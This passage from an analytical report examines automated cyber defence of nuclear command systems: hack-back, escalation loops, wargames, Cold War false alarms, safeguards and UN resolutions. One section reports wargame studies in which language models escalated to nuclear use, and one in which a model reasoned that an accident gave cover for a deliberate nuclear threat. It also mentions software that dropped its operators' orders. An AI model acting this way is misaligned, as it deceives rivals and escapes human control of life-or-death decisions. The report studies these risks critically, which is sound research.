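The best-known plan for automatic hack-back is MonsterMind, an NSA programme that Snowden described to the journalist James Bamford in *Wired* in August 2014. Its software would look for traffic patterns that indicated a known or suspected foreign attack and block the attack from entering the country. Programs that could do this had existed for decades, but MonsterMind would also "automatically fire back, with no human involvement" (main passage quoted in Techdirt's *Snowden*, 2014).

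Snowden worried about misattribution. Someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, he said, "and then we end up shooting back at a Russian hospital." He also objected that the NSA would have to intercept practically all private communications entering the United States.

The only public evidence for MonsterMind is Snowden's account in an interview, which described the programme as still "in the works". The NSA declined to discuss the specifics, and there is no public confirmation that it finished or used the programme. Firing back could have meant anything from interrupting a connection to destroying a machine. Snowden described a defence against foreign cyberattacks in general, so we can infer little from it about plans for NC3. But his account does suggest that somebody at the agency took automatic hack-back seriously enough to start work on it.

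People have hacked back without serious consequences. When the United States found Russian intruders in its unclassified networks in 1998 and 1999, its own hackers broke into Russian computers. The deputy secretary of defense told Congress in a secret briefing that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war", but no war followed. But the two countries were not in a nuclear crisis, and people chose the operation in order to gather information.

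### When both sides automate

If both states have software that fires back, each program's response can set off the other's. Let *x* be the strength of the original action, and *k* the strength of each response divided by that of the action that provoked it. After *n* responses, the strength is

*x* × *k*ⁿ.

Suppose each response is *k* times as strong as the action it answers. The exchange dies out if *k* is below 1 and escalates if *k* is above 1. Two cautious governments might order proportionate responses, so that *k* should be exactly 1. But if each program overestimates the damage to its own side by 20 per cent, *k* becomes 1.2, and the tenth response is about six times as strong as the original action. If each response takes ten seconds, the exchange reaches that level in less than two minutes.

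Real exchanges would be less smooth, since each side has a limited number of tools and reachable targets. But two programs could still escalate without a fault in either one. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen watched two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon raise the price of a book about flies to more than $23 million. One program charged slightly less than its competitor and the other charged about 27 per cent more, and either rule would have been harmless if a person had been setting the other price.

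Two defences that act only inside their own networks can't easily get into such a loop, because blocking an intruder gives the other side's software nothing to retaliate against. One exception would be a program whose list of hostile addresses included the line that the two governments use to talk to each other, because it could cut that line just when they needed it.

### Accepting the machine's account

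Officers who join a fast exchange late will rely on software to learn what has happened, and automation bias makes them less likely to question it. SIPRI warns that an opaque recommendation from decision-support software can push a commander towards acting, and that operators may lose skills they no longer practise. *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* (Johnson and Krabill, 2020) points out that people may also trust such software too little and ignore it when it is right.

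Johnson and Krabill write that staff at the North American Aerospace Defense Command have under three minutes to judge whether the first signs of a missile attack are real. The specialists who could explain a cyber alert may also be absent when leaders meet. Buchanan and Cunningham expect generalists to be alarmed by intrusions that specialists would consider routine.

A person in the chain reduces errors only to the extent that their judgement is independent of the software. If software wrongly classifies one outage in 20 as an attack, and officers with their own sources catch four out of five of these mistakes, one outage in 100 is still reported to the leader as an attack. If the officers simply pass on the software's conclusions, a general will wrongly report an attack to the leader in one outage in 20.

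### From first alert to raised readiness

The following hypothetical crisis uses only the mechanisms described so far. Two nuclear-armed states, Blue and Red, are in a standoff over an island. Both have defensive software that is allowed to counterattack.

| Time | What happens | Kind of action |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Blue's software finds a hidden program at a satellite ground station. Red planted it two years ago to spy. | Internal |
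| 02:01 | The software isolates the infected computers. Blue loses some warning data until a backup takes over. | Internal |
| 02:02 | Under a rule that officers approved months ago, the software disables the server in Red that controls the program. Nobody in Blue knows that the server also carries data from Red's warning radars. | Outward |
| 02:03 | Red's software traces the attack and disables the gateway it came through. The gateway also serves one of Blue's bomber bases. | Outward |
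| 02:06 | Blue's duty officers see an intrusion, a gap in the satellite data and a silent bomber base. The software labels all this an attack on nuclear command, and they report it as one. | Human, based on the software's account |
| 02:20 | Blue's leader orders the bombers to disperse, so that a strike could not destroy them on the ground. | Nuclear readiness |
| 02:35 | Red, with part of its radar data missing, learns that the bombers are moving and sends out its mobile missiles. | Nuclear readiness |

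A purely internal defence would have stopped at 02:01. Red's spies would have lost their access, but Red would have had no failure in its own network to explain. Blue's leader would still have heard about an intruder at a ground station during a standoff, and might have raised readiness for that reason alone. But the backup was working, and the bomber base would not have gone silent. Because of the hack-back at 02:02, Red was losing its radar data as well as a source of intelligence.

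Requiring an officer's approval at 02:02 might not have helped, because the officer would have had the same incomplete information about Red's server and might well have said yes. A delay would have been more useful if it gave Blue time to find out what else the server did.

Blue could also have telephoned Red. To reassure Blue, Red would have had to admit that it was spying and persuade Blue that it intended nothing more. Buchanan and Cunningham doubt that an intruder could make such a promise believable, since it could use the same access to attack. In 2020 they found that the United States and China had no crisis communications channel specifically for cyber incidents.

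### What nuclear doctrines threaten

Some nuclear-armed states have said that they may respond to a cyberattack on NC3 with nuclear weapons. These statements are meant to deter such attacks and do not commit the states to a nuclear response.

The United States has been the most explicit. As Acton noted in 2020, its declared policy at the time, set out in the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, specifically raised the option of a nuclear response to non-nuclear attacks on nuclear command and warning systems. The 2022 review was vaguer. It gave nuclear weapons the role of deterring nuclear attack and "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks", in a passage quoted in The Blaze's *Pentagon changes postwar policy to allow nuclear strikes against non-nuclear threats*.

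The Pentagon has not replaced either text with a new posture review. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) reports that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, told senators in March that the 2018 review was sufficient. The Pentagon began a less formal strategy review instead. In August, Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, confirmed that declared policy would not change, according to Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). It is uncertain whether this means the 2018 or the 2022 wording, but neither rules out a nuclear response to a cyberattack on NC3.

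One condition for possible nuclear use in Russia's current policy, adopted in November 2024, is enemy action against critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt nuclear retaliation. The condition depends on the action's effect, not its means, so a cyberattack could meet it, even one aimed at something else.

Britain is deliberately vague about when it would use nuclear weapons. It has promised not to use them against non-nuclear states that keep to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2021, it reserved the right to review that promise if emerging technologies posed a threat comparable to chemical or biological weapons. Such a threat could conceivably include a cyberattack, but the statement does not mention NC3. The promise also does not apply to nuclear-armed rivals such as Russia.

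China, by contrast, has declared that it would use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack. But Johnson and Krabill report that Chinese analysts consider an intrusion into China's NC3 highly escalatory, even if the intruder only wants to spy.

A doctrine that threatens nuclear retaliation for attacks on NC3 can deter attackers who know what they are targeting, but it does not restrain a hack-back program that disables a server without detecting that radar data pass through it. The doctrine also makes such an unintended attack more dangerous, because the attack could prompt nuclear retaliation.

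The Pentagon's strategy review could both reduce and increase this danger. Colby reportedly wants to put less emphasis on *damage limitation*, the plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can launch. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026) argues that this plan gives Russia and China a reason to launch early in a crisis, so dropping it would reduce some risks. But the review is also expected to recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes, which the association thinks would make nuclear war more likely. A president who believed NC3 was under attack would then have more small nuclear responses available.

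### The case that better defence calms a crisis

Much of the danger in these scenarios comes from leaders' fear that they are about to lose control of their nuclear forces, which gives them a reason to use those forces early, whether or not the threat is real. A defence that reliably keeps intruders out, and that leaders trust, removes much of that reason.

Better detection also makes the absence of alarms more informative. Acton observes that a state which doubts its ability to detect a cyberattack could rationally conclude that it might be under attack even when it has seen no sign of one. If leaders in a crisis put the chance of an intruder at 10 per cent, silence from a detector that catches 30 per cent of intruders lowers that chance only to about 7 per cent. Silence from a detector that catches 99 per cent lowers it to about 0.1 per cent.

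Horowitz and colleagues worry about automation bias, but they also argue that automation could make nuclear operations more reliable and give decision-makers longer to think. If software can isolate an infected relay and bring up another within seconds, the leader can wait to decide until technicians have found out what happened. Johnson and Krabill suggest that machine learning may also help technicians identify the attacker, for example by matching fragments of code to known malware. A state would then be less likely to blame its opponent for something a third party did.

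Stronger cyber defence would also help before a crisis. Acton warns that governments afraid of hackers might remove the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, or give junior officers authority to launch if communications fail. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, finds that cyber vulnerabilities encourage states to delegate launch authority or turn to automation. A government that trusted its network would have less need for such measures or for automatic retaliation. A rival that doubted it could break into that network would have less reason to hope that a cyberattack could make a first strike succeed.

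Supporters of this view can add that the escalation scenarios may exaggerate how states react to hacking. Buchanan and Cunningham review studies that found little connection between cyberattacks and escalation. States rarely retaliate with force, perhaps because most cyberattacks do too little damage to justify it. Moderate officials can also use uncertainty about an intruder's intentions to argue for restraint. A Chinese military book from 2013 described cyber reconnaissance as unlikely to start a war.

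These findings are less reassuring for NC3. When Buchanan and Cunningham wrote, the United States had not had a military crisis with China or Russia since those countries acquired cyber capabilities, so there was no record of how leaders behave when they find an intruder during such a crisis. The surveys and simulations also relied mostly on American participants. Buchanan and Cunningham don't think escalation is inevitable, but they conclude that nobody can dismiss the risk.

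### When each case holds

The calming effect depends on the defence working and on leaders having good reason to believe it works. Unjustified confidence could be worse than doubt if it leads a government to take more risks in a crisis. The defence also has to recover quickly from its own false positives, or it will cause the kind of outages that frighten people.

An automated defence could cause escalation if rivals don't see it as defensive. Johnson and Krabill warn that when one state makes its nuclear forces harder to disable, others may see a threat to their own ability to retaliate. Red has fairly little to fear from software that only protects Blue's relays, because it doesn't help Blue destroy Red's missiles. But if the software can enter foreign networks, Red can't tell whether Blue will use that access only to stop intruders, and Blue would have no convincing way to prove it.

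The case for expecting escalation is strongest when software is allowed to act abroad, the networks it touches have both nuclear and conventional uses, and leaders have only minutes to decide. It is stronger still if the target state already fears a disarming strike, which seems to describe China better than the United States. Russian experts disagree about the risk to their own country. Acton cites three who consider its nuclear command network too isolated to hack, and another who calls cyber weapons probably the most dangerous of the new non-nuclear threats to that network.

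Internal defence can also contribute to escalation, by discovering a spy at a bad moment or cutting off warning data, but it brings benefits that leaders could not get by leaving the intruder alone. The extra risks of hack-back are harder to justify, because most of what would reassure a leader, such as a clean network, a working backup and time to investigate, comes from internal defence. Hack-back could still be worth considering if an attacker kept returning faster than the defenders could recover. Even then, the attacker might switch to another server within minutes, while the owner of the disabled server was still trying to work out who had attacked it.

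## What do wargames and past false alarms show?

There is no public record of software defending NC3 during a nuclear crisis, so nobody can check the escalation scenarios against a real case. Researchers have instead run wargames with people and, more recently, AI models. Evidence also comes from Cold War false alarms, when officers had only minutes to work out whether the warnings on their screens were real.

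### A wargame about hacked nuclear forces

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* describes the most relevant game, which Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with 580 players in 115 teams. They held sessions at the US Naval War College and Sandia National Laboratories, and in Norway and Thailand, among other places. About 71 per cent of the players were American, and more than half had at least 15 years of professional experience. Only 15 per cent called themselves cyber experts, and 16 per cent nuclear experts.

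Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country whose equally strong neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more serious crisis, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Some teams had an *exploit*, meaning access to the neighbour's NC3 that would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for a while. Some had a *vulnerability*, meaning their intelligence service reported that the neighbour had the same kind of access to their own NC3. The organisers assigned exploits and vulnerabilities at random.

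| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. In the second, only teams with an exploit for hacking the neighbour used them. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 29 teams, and about nine teams used nuclear weapons. If the exploit had made no difference, the chance that all nine would be among the half of the teams that had it is about (½)⁹, or one in 500, so this result is unlikely to be luck. The differences in alert rates could easily be luck, because each group had so few teams.

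The exploit seems to have made players overconfident. The organisers used almost the same cautious wording for both cards, but players tended to believe in their own access and play down the neighbour's. More than 80 per cent of the teams with an exploit used it in the second crisis. A little over 30 per cent of the teams without one also wrote such an attack into their plans. Many teams wanted to disable the neighbour's nuclear forces, and 19 of them combined the cyberattack with other kinds of attack on those forces.

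Vulnerable teams were more cautious, often because they doubted that their own weapons would work. This is evidence against the fear that a state which finds its command network compromised will rush to use its weapons before it loses them. But many teams also tried to get around the vulnerability by giving launch authority to lower-level commanders or to machines. One planned to announce that every nuclear site, submarines included, could retaliate on its own if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Another told commanders to launch after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, so an officer who mistook a software fault for a hack could have started a nuclear war.

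These plans support the argument that better cyber defence would make a dead hand less tempting. In the table, however, teams with an exploit and no vulnerability of their own used nuclear weapons about twice as often as teams with both. The difference is about three teams, so it may be due to chance. If it is real, a state that secures its own network while keeping a way into its rival's could become bolder. Among teams without an exploit, having no vulnerability made no difference to nuclear use.

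The game was also simpler than a real crisis. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis and never faced an opponent who responded. The exploit was more powerful than any real one is likely to be, because the organisers wanted to test the worst case. Each team was either vulnerable or safe, whereas a government using defensive software would be partly protected and unsure how well.

### Autonomous weapons in a conventional crisis

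The research institute RAND looked at autonomy more directly in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). The report's lead author, Yuna Wong, describes the game in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant regional power, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems. Wong says that it was "a different game" once the fighting had killed people. The designers had thought that the robots might destroy one another without anybody caring much.

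RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. According to Wong, the machines escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". This fits the danger of two programs firing back at each other. But the game was exploratory and dealt with conventional forces, and someone presumably had to decide how machines that did not yet exist would behave. It suggests that fast escalation is plausible but does not show how likely it is.

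Players also signalled resolve by raising or lowering their machines' autonomy. Defensive software would be a poor tool for this because, while a rival can see that a ship has no crew, it can't see whether a program in a command centre isolates computers by itself or needs an analyst's approval first.

It is also unclear how much rivals would care. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports on crisis games from 2023 in which players were randomly given different amounts of information about a rival great power's use of AI. The differences had no observable effect on their strategies. Knowing that the other side has AI may matter less than what its AI does, which caused the players' problems in the RAND game.

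### Language models as governments

Since 2024, researchers have also run wargames in which language models make the decisions. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is the main early study. In each run, a single model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade deals to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in three opening situations: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a nation used nuclear weapons.

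These models are now long out of date, but newer ones have also escalated. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the simulation randomly made its moves more extreme. None of the models ever made even a small concession.

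Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in about one in six games without a deadline and in every game with one. Only some scenarios had deadlines, and other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference. Still, a model that seems restrained in a test without time pressure may behave differently when it has 15 minutes to decide.

Payne also included accidents, which resemble the problem of automated hack-back. The simulation occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one. It told that model about the change, but the opponent saw only the action and couldn't tell whether it was deliberate. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and some models tried to exploit the confusion. In one case, Claude wrote that its accident might give cover for a deliberate nuclear threat, because the other side might take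 both as part of a plan. A state whose software had damaged a foreign warning radar by mistake would have to persuade its rival that it was not exploiting the accident in the same way.

### Disagreement about the models' behaviour

The largest study is much less alarming. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising, and for the escalation scenarios they compared the plain text with versions that stressed a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a nuclear strike. They asked every question five times, for about 380,000 answers in all. Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of its answers on escalation. Threats were more common, and models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending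 on the model.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they count. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts games in which a model used nuclear weapons at least once, and his games lasted about 16 turns on average. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of using them each turn, it would do so in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games (1 − 0.98¹⁶). That is well below Payne's 64 to 86 per cent, so something about the games must have made the models more likely to use nuclear weapons.

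Analysts disagree about why models escalate in wargames. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the writing on nuclear strategy from which models learn, which is full of threats and resolve but contains much less about how to back down or accept a defeat. They also argue that games played only by models provide evidence about models but little about how people would act.

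League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the escalation comes from the rules of the games. In their test, two AI-run nuclear states with a border dispute found ways out of a crisis, even after one of them received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out only when the researchers told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version just a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they don't know which difference from Payne's set-up mattered. If they are right that objectives matter, telling a defensive program to "stop the attack" could make it behave much more aggressively than telling it to "keep the link working".

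Comparisons with people would help, but there are few, and Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, it found that the models were significantly more aggressive, but those models are also old.

### From national policy to a suspect computer

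In these studies, a model runs a country. A program that defends a network has a much narrower job, choosing among a few actions such as isolating or restoring a machine. It has no territory to win, no reputation for toughness to protect and no option of a nuclear strike. There is also usually a right answer, at least afterwards, because the machine either had an intruder or didn't. Jensen and colleagues had no correct answers to score the models against. Many defensive programs are also not language models.

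So neither Payne's 86 per cent nor Jensen's 23 per cent is an estimate of the chance that a defensive program will escalate. Such a program could be far safer than these models and still do harm, because leaders might misread a relay station's silence. We can learn more about the program by testing whether it detects intruders correctly, and more about how leaders would react from wargames with human players.

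The models' inconsistency seems more likely to carry over to cyber defence. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question about escalation five times, with the options in random order, a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 per cent of the questions. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a language model summarised a cyber incident for a commander, it might call the same outage an attack in one run and a fault in the next. Developers could test for this by giving the model the same logs many times.

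The results are also more relevant if the program can act abroad. Deciding whether to disable a server in another country is a small foreign policy decision that involves a rival, so the effects of deadlines, objectives and misread accidents matter much more than they do for a program that can only reboot its own machines.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Real officers have faced false data about a nuclear attack several times. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) showed a large Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) explains that the data came from software that simulated an attack to test NORAD's computers. The simulated data had somehow fed into the live display. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

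The same data appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. According to a memorandum to President Carter, published by the National Security Archive, the system was designed to pass such warnings automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Automation therefore spread the mistake before anyone could check it. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard.

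Officers found the error because the other warning systems showed no launches, but they had very little time. Robert Gates, later secretary of defense, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that the alarm was false. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Gates heard the story second-hand, so the details are uncertain.

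On 3 June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused a false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command centres a message giving the number of incoming missiles, normally 000, partly to check that the lines were working. The chip replaced some of the zeros with a 2. Strategic Air Command's screens showed 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off.

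Again, the satellites and radars had detected nothing. By one declassified timeline, NORAD reported this about three minutes after the first false reading, but the alert lasted roughly another half-hour. Three days later the fault came back while NORAD was trying to find its cause. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers contained this alarm at a lower level, although some bomber crews started their engines again.

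The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to resolve because the sensors were wrong. A new satellite warning system reported the launch of one American missile, then four more. It had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only a few minutes before he had to report, and the ground radars could not yet have detected a missile. He later said he called it a false alarm partly because he didn't trust the new system and partly because he thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

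### What changes when somebody is trying to deceive

None of these alarms was a cyberattack, and nobody designed the errors to be convincing. A count that jumps from 2 to 200 looks odd, and so does an attack with five missiles. An intruder would choose a believable number, try to falsify the satellite and radar data together, and perhaps wait for a crisis. The officers of 1979 and 1980 also had no reason to suspect that an intruder had tampered with their other sensors.

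The American cases show that an intruder could do damage without touching the sensors. In 1980 the false numbers entered the messages between NORAD and the other command centres, and somebody with access to the computer involved could have inserted them on purpose. Officers would probably have discovered the deception as they discovered the 1980 error, by checking the sensor data, as long as they could still get that data by another route.

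Software might have cleared up the 1980 alarm faster. A simple rule that compared the number in the message with the number from the sensors would have found the mismatch within seconds, without using machine learning or controlling anything. But software that treated the strange messages as a hack and isolated NORAD could have made matters worse by cutting off the people who knew that the sensors had detected nothing. The faulty message was itself partly a safety check on the lines, and a monitoring program would be another safeguard that could fail in its own ways.

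After the June alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter to expect further malfunctions, but said that "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible mistake. People stopped all four alarms, but this is weaker evidence for his claim than it sounds. If each alarm had carried a 10 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of surviving all four would have been 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The National Security Archive also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argues that officials might have reacted more dangerously if relations with Moscow had been in crisis or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time.

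The officers needed time as well as good judgement. In another false alarm, a warning system reported a missile from a submarine off the coast of Oregon. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, took the call, and the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### What nobody has tested in public

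No published wargame appears to have tested how leaders respond when defensive software inside NC3 isolates a working relay by mistake. Schneider's *Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023* comes closest, since it varied the structure of the early-warning network and the cyber vulnerabilities of nuclear platforms, but these are weaknesses in the network rather than actions by its defenders. There also seems to be no public comparison of human and automated defenders on equipment like that of a nuclear command network.

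Secrecy is one reason for the gap. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025) points out that researchers who want to study AI in nuclear crises have to design games around systems that are classified or do not exist yet. Governments may have run such tests without publishing them. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that far too much of the writing on this subject rests on unfounded hypotheses about what hackers can do and how nuclear decision-makers would respond. That criticism applies to many of the arguments for and against automated defence.

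Researchers could run a better experiment without secret data. Teams could face the same crisis and the same outage at a relay station. Some would learn at once that their own software had caused the outage, some would learn ten minutes later, and some would also hear that the software had disabled a foreign server. Researchers could then compare how often the teams in each group raised their nuclear readiness.

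Wargames would need many more players than any has had so far to reliably detect changes in rare outcomes such as nuclear use. An 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in nuclear use from 5 to 10 per cent, using the usual statistical threshold, would require more than 400 teams in each group. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* had 115 teams in total. It would be more practical to measure something common, such as alerts, or to ask each team how likely it thinks it is that an attack caused the outage.

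## What safeguards and rules apply?

People can reduce much of the danger in automated defence by limiting what the software is allowed to do. Most limits have a drawback, because a rule that prevents a wrong response can also delay a correct one. Governments have also promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but most of those promises are about launching, and software can affect a nuclear crisis long before anybody considers a launch.

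### Six ways to limit the software

A safeguard costs speed if it slows the defenders' detection of an intrusion, their decision or their response.

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Acting only inside one's own network | Damage to a bystander's computer or a rival's warning system | None for containing the intruder, who keeps a working server and may return sooner |
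| A short list of approved, reversible steps | Improvised actions, such as switching off a monitor | None for steps on the list; a wait for a person for anything else |
| Human approval before cutting a nuclear link | A false positive that silences a genuine warning or order | Probably minutes, the largest cost of the six |
| Independent backup links | One mistake that stops every message | Seconds or minutes to switch, often to a link that carries less data |
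| Manual fallback | A defence program that crashes or ignores its operators | Minutes or more, but only when staff use it |
| Separation from launch functions | A hijacked defence program that blocks or forges launch orders | None elsewhere; people must handle attacks on launch systems at human speed |

Keeping autonomous weapons inside one's own network has the fewest drawbacks, but it isn't always clear where that network ends. Some American warning radars are in Britain and Greenland, and private companies own some of the satellites that carry military traffic. Officials would have to list beforehand which equipment counts as part of the network, and agree the list with the equipment's owners.

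A separate, simpler program needs to enforce the list of approved steps, because an AI agent might not obey an instruction to follow it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) expects that enforcing what advanced AI agents must not do will be far harder than directing them towards specific tasks. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, thinks agents would need both kinds of control before they could safely work in NC3, if they ever can.

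Even a reversible step can keep a link down for much of the time if it is repeated. Suppose the software may cut a link for two minutes and must then reconnect it. An attacker who can set off a new alarm one minute after each reconnection will keep the link down two-thirds of the time without breaking into it. If the software may cut the link only once an hour, the link will be down about 3 per cent of the time. But unless a person intervened, a real intruder would then have the other 58 minutes of each hour to work.

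Human approval is the hardest safeguard to design. If officers take four minutes to answer the software's request, they will stop an intruder who needs ten minutes but not one who needs three. They also have to examine each request properly, and if the software sends 50 requests a day, they will probably start approving them without looking.

Designers must also choose what happens if nobody answers. If the software cuts the link after a minute without a reply, it is acting on its own, and people only have a chance to object. If it leaves the link open, an intruder can succeed by keeping the officers busy. Leaving the link open seems safer when it carries launch orders, because crews check that each order is genuine. For a warning sensor, the software could let the data through but mark it as suspect, so officers would still have the readings and would know to check them against other sensors.

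Backup links make speed less important, as long as the same defence software does not guard them all.

A physical switch would be a better manual fallback than an on-screen command because it would work even if the program dropped its operators' orders, as the CAGE simulator did. A disloyal insider could use the switch to turn off the defence, so it might need two people to operate it. Staff would also have to spend time in peacetime practising without the software, so that they could work faster in an emergency.

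Software kept separate from launch functions could still monitor the launch systems through a one-way link, hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. It could raise an alarm but could not send the launch systems anything. A state with a dead hand would also need to ensure that its retaliation system does not treat a link cut by the state's own software as a sign that the leaders are dead.

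### Do promises of human control cover a warning sensor?

Suppose defensive software detects unusual commands at a ground station that receives data from a missile-warning satellite. It isolates the station without human approval, but there turns out to have been no intrusion. For six minutes, officers have only radar data and can't check it against the satellite's. Nobody has launched anything, and the leader still has full authority over the nuclear forces.

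In the best-known promise, made on 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that their countries would "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This does not cover the software's action here, which has changed what the president knows but left the decision to a human. If the radars reported a missile during those six minutes, the president would have to decide without the satellite data, and the promise would not have been broken. The promise is also non-binding, and in 2025 Shanahan thought it was unclear whether later administrations would follow through.

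American law has a similar gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* quotes section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Under this section, no use of AI for deterrence should weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons takes "positive human actions". Presumably a person has to do something to carry out the order, and failing to object is not enough. This would count strongly against an automatic launch system. But the rule applies to carrying out a president's decision, and the software isolated the sensor before there was any such decision.

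The section is also a statement of policy, which sets a direction for the government but does not ban any particular program. Congress passes a new defence act every year, so later acts may have added to it. The 2023 edition of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons exempts cyber software, so it does not restrict such programs either.

In a 2022 paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep people in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Warning sensors exist to inform such decisions, so the promise could cover them, but a government could still argue that one sensor was not critical while the radars were working. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI, and that the State Department put wording similar to the promise in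 a draft of its declaration on military AI but left it out of the final version.

The broadest text is resolution 80/23, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems themselves, "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". On a plain reading, this covers the isolated sensor and also software that follows fixed rules and uses no AI. Including such software is sensible, because a simple rule can wrongly cut off a sensor, just as a trained model can.

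Governments could read even this resolution narrowly. They might call it oversight if an officer was watching the software and could reconnect the station. They might also disagree about whether the sensor is part of NC3. The SIPRI report *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) says that the Chinese use the term mainly for command-and-control software, while the American definition includes the infrastructure for situational awareness. It also found that states had not defined which actions must stay under human oversight. Like most General Assembly resolutions, this one is not legally binding.

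### The UN votes

Mexico proposed the resolution. In the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, 115 states voted for it, 8 voted against and 44 abstained. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations.

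*Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the text. China, India and Pakistan abstained, and the others voted against it. France and Britain were among those opposed, even though the text takes note of their own promise of human control.

Supporters had different reasons for voting yes. Zimbabwe (2025) wanted nuclear weapons to remain under "total and uncompromised human control" until states eliminate them, and said its vote did not license their use. Egypt supported the aim but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in trying to win over the nuclear states, which "still elected to turn their back" (United Nations, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025).

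Switzerland also voted in favour, but it thought the text covered too little of what human control means for nuclear weapons. It abstained on one paragraph, partly because the references to malfunction and intrusion seemed to confuse general digital risks with risks specific to AI. Japan abstained on the whole resolution, citing the need to balance AI's risks against its opportunities.

The American reasons are less clear. The US delegate did not mention this resolution when explaining several votes on 3 November, and referred to a joint statement by the three Western nuclear powers, France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), for their position on several other nuclear texts. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes a US objection to a broader resolution on military AI, which the United States said risked leading to "a global governance regime designed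 to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The United States may have had similar worries about the nuclear resolution.

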